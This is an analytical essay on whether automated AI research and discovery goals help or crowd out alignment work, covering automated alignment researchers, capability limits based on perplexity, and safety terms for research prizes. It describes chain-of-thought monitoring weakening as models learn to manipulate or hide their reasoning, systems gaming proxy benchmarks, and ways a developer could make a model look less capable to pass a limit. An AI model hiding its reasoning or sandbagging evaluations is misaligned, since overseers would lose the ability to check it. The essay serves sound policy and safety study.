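With so little data on total effort, the best evidence about the sign of g comes from particular kinds of work. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is among those who think discovery and safety can help each other. He calls alignment the core problem in AI research, describing it as getting AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, and hopes automated researchers will do much of the work on it. A company that reached OpenAI's 2028 milestone could assign its automated researcher to alignment as easily as to making stronger models.

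This hope has some precedent. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese critique of Pachocki's essay, recounts two of his examples of safety methods that developed together with more capable models. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning steps a model writes down as it works. This monitoring became possible only once models reasoned in writing.

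Huxiu objects that if the two kinds of progress go together, the slowdown Pachocki wants would hold back safety as well. This would be true of a slowdown that stopped all research, but a narrower one can spare safety work, as OpenAI tried to do with its August restrictions on Astra.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI can do alignment research without people directing it. It used automated researchers built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each researcher worked on one type of failure, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). It searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained a smaller model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then checked the model's scores on public safety benchmarks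 and tried to improve them.

The strongest methods significantly reduced all ten types of failure Chen and colleagues studied and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Because the systems were optimising a proxy, they could have learned only to pass the public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on a benchmark the systems had not trained against, in automated audits that held longer conversations with the model, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over to all three.

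They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers' methods did worse than the best automated ones, and the automated systems did no better when they started from human ideas. Part of the gap may come from picking the best of many automated attempts. But a developer would also keep only the best method, so the comparison is relevant to what the systems could contribute in practice.

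Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automated research as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. For this kind of research, the evidence suggests that pursuing more capable models helps safety work rather than crowding it out, because a more capable model can do more of the experiments that make other models safer.

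### Why safety may still fall behind

An agent that can raise a safety score by trying different training methods can probably raise a coding score in the same way. In a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research look like very similar technologies. He would prefer AI that was worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or, ideally, medical research.

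If he is right, the choice of goal matters a great deal. A Nobel-level discovery in medicine requires a system that understands disease, while an automated AI researcher has to be able to build its own successor. Supporters of the second goal defend it as good for safety, but it also speeds up the danger most directly.

AI scientists may also help with some kinds of safety work more than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three kinds: designing and running experiments; conceptual work, such as deciding what an aligned system should do and how to measure it; and directly making a particular system more aligned. He expects agents to become good at experiments first. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, although people usually do it alongside the experiments, and says it is often the hardest part. Chen and colleagues' systems started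 with benchmarks that people had built.

Capability research can therefore pull ahead of alignment research even if automation speeds up both. Suppose coding and experiments make up 80 per cent of capability research but only 40 per cent of alignment research. If agents do those parts ten times as fast, capability research becomes about 3.6 times faster and alignment research about 1.6 times faster. Safety researchers get more done, but they have less time to study each model before a stronger one arrives.

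Automating the remaining work carries its own risk. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that people find hard to supervise, because a reviewer with flawed judgement will let its errors through. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark to test whether a fix worked in their own experiment, but no benchmark can test a proposal for controlling systems much more intelligent than people.

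Progress in AI can also weaken a safety method that it once made possible. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Huxiu summarises his reasons: models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, they are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and stronger pretraining lets them think well without writing anything down. Because better models first made safety work easier here and later made it harder, g may not keep the same sign for long.

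According to Kahn, OpenAI admits in its report on the research intern that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Kahn also finds a circular argument in Pachocki's essay, which offers more powerful AI as the remedy for powerful AI. Its strongest reason for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences against other AI systems. The argument is less circular if rivals will build such systems anyway, but it then depends on what they do and would be much weaker if everyone slowed down.

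Outside OpenAI's staff, Paul Christiano is similarly uncertain. He invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution during a period of very rapid progress. Several approaches together could do better than any one alone. If three independent methods each had a 40 per cent chance of working, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.6³). But methods that all rely on people's ability to judge a model's answers could easily fail together.

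Pachocki concludes that developers should accelerate alignment research and also slow down. He writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI published the essay on the same day as its figures on the research intern, and three days after releasing Astra.

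The timing isn't strong evidence of insincerity, even if it looks bad, because a scientist who sees research accelerating has more reason to worry about it. Later actions are more informative. OpenAI paused much of its most advanced work that month, and in November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both companies gave up time they could have used to get closer to automated research.

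### Safety as its own grand challenge

If famous goals attract effort, a famous safety goal should attract effort to safety work. OpenAI tried this in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

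OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

This is the clearest case of safety losing out at a leading developer, but Leike said it lost out to products. OpenAI did not announce its dates for automated research until 17 months later. The episode is therefore evidence that commercial rewards crowd out safety, but it does not show whether discovery goals do.

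The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total. Outsiders had no regular figures with which to check even this smaller commitment.

Prizes for alignment face a harder problem, which is recognising success. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get a model to report what it really knows, even when people cannot check the answer. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly in awards of $5,000 to $20,000 for promising ideas. A computer could not confirm that a proposal solved the problem, and Chen and colleagues still list the problem among tasks that are hard to supervise.

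Finding failures is easier to reward. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in 2022 and 2023, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Anyone could check an entry by running models of different sizes. Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none was good enough for either of the two higher awards.

The UK's AI Security Institute chose to award grants through its Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and offers research teams up to £1 million each, plus access to computing. Like ARIA's grants for AI scientists, these can pay for work whose value nobody can specify in advance. The £15 million is modest by industry standards, at roughly twice the higher estimate of what OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run cost.

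A safety target can also crowd out other safety work. Anthropic says measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging, while existing tools can quantify common failures such as deception. Researchers who need to show a sponsor results will therefore tend to work on reducing the failures they can measure. This work is useful, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest AI can increasingly do it. But it would be a poor use of scarce human experts if it drew them away from the conceptual questions that Cotton-Barratt thinks will be harder to automate.

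### Limits used as targets

Developers could agree on a limit that they may pass only after meeting a safety condition, instead of rewarding safety directly. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and they want every leading company to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

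This design could change the incentives in the two-task model. If a developer has to show that it can monitor a model before it may train a stronger one, safety research becomes a step towards the next discovery. Even a company that cared only about discovery would then have a reason to fund safety research. The benefit depends on whether the limit is based on the right measure.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, instead. Pachocki argues that pretraining, the first stage of training, produces most of a model's intelligence, and that other methods mainly harness it.

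*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says the measure has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. OpenAI also put itself at some disadvantage by publishing its scores, since competitors can see how far it has got.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores, offered to collaborate on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

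OpenAI's history supports his point about what the measure misses. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would probably have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model that predicted text better, and allowed GPT-5.2, which was far more useful for research.

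Gaming this limit would mean making a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to words that contain a Z.

Another version would be harder to spot. A developer could train a model with a perplexity of 4 to give a probability of one in a trillion to the tokens that make up 1 per cent of the test. Its perplexity would rise to about 5.2, although it would predict the other 99 per cent as well as before. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors who can read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company can have honest reasons to change how its model divides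 text into tokens or what it trains the model to predict.

The push towards reinforcement learning is another form of crowding out. A company barred from improving pretraining will move its researchers and chips to whatever the rule still allows. OpenAI's experience with a model trained for persistence suggests that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, so the limit could shift effort from a safer method to a riskier one.

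In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would remain under the limit. Among reasoning models with openly available weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under the limit, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9 years across the interval. Ivanov is unsure that the result transfers to those companies. They would also put more effort into the remaining methods than they did when pretraining was open to them, so the delay could be shorter.

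A limit on trained models also leaves companies free to discover better training methods and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these methods, or that a company could use them all at once when the limit loosened, making its models improve very suddenly. They would prefer to also restrict research on pretraining methods. Christiano similarly argues that companies should pause such progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

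Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a flawed limit would still gain time, and that developers could improve it after seeing how companies got round it. They recognize that an incomplete rule might crowd out better ones, but think having any shared standard is probably worth that risk. Their position is reasonable if the first limit is provisional, but it would be much weaker if governments treated compliance with a perplexity limit as proof that a model was safe.

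Companies that are behind object to a slowdown for a different reason. Huxiu argues that the leader would keep its position and the others would never catch up. A limit on absolute ability partly answers this, since the leader would reach it first and have to wait while the others continued. The objection is stronger against expensive audits or licences, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

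### Terms a challenge could include

The organisers of a discovery challenge can act without waiting for such an agreement. They could make safety work a condition of entry. If they only awarded points for it, a team might accept a poor safety score in return for a more impressive discovery. In the two-task model with g at 0.5 and a at 2, a team left to itself does no safety work. If the rules require safety effort of 0.67, its discovery effort falls from 2 to 1.67, or about 17 per cent. The team will probably do no more than the rules require, so the organisers have to set the requirement high enough.

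Organisers could reasonably require a safety case from each team. The team should submit it before the run begins, while the organisers can still refuse permission, and somebody outside the team should test its assumptions. The amount of detail should depend on the danger. A program that solves puzzles on the organisers' isolated computers might need a page, while a robot that handles pathogens would need much more. If every team had to provide the same detail, the paperwork would favour large companies over university teams.

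Teams should also report their failed attempts and any incidents, to warn other teams about problems they might share. But a team will hide an incident if the penalty for reporting it is too high. If one hidden incident in four eventually becomes public, the penalty for hiding must be more than four times the penalty for reporting to deter hiding. The simplest solution is not to penalize honest reports and to disqualify teams that conceal serious incidents.

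Records of human approval would show whether anyone was really in charge. For each hazardous or irreversible action, the record could include who approved it, what information they saw, how long they took and any changes they demanded. These approvals should not lower the system's autonomy score. Organisers could test for careless approval by adding harmless but obviously unacceptable requests to a trial run. A reviewer who approves half of such requests has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of rejecting ten in a row.

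Safety terms in a prize's rules bind only teams that want the prize or the organiser's recognition. OpenAI did not intend to claim Clay's million dollars, so such terms would not have constrained its Navier–Stokes run. An organiser could refuse to recognise a result that lacks a safety case, which might matter to a company that wants publicity. But mathematicians would use a correct proof whether or not it qualified, and the company would still get most of the credit. To bind such a company, safety terms would have to come from law or from an agreement with its competitors.
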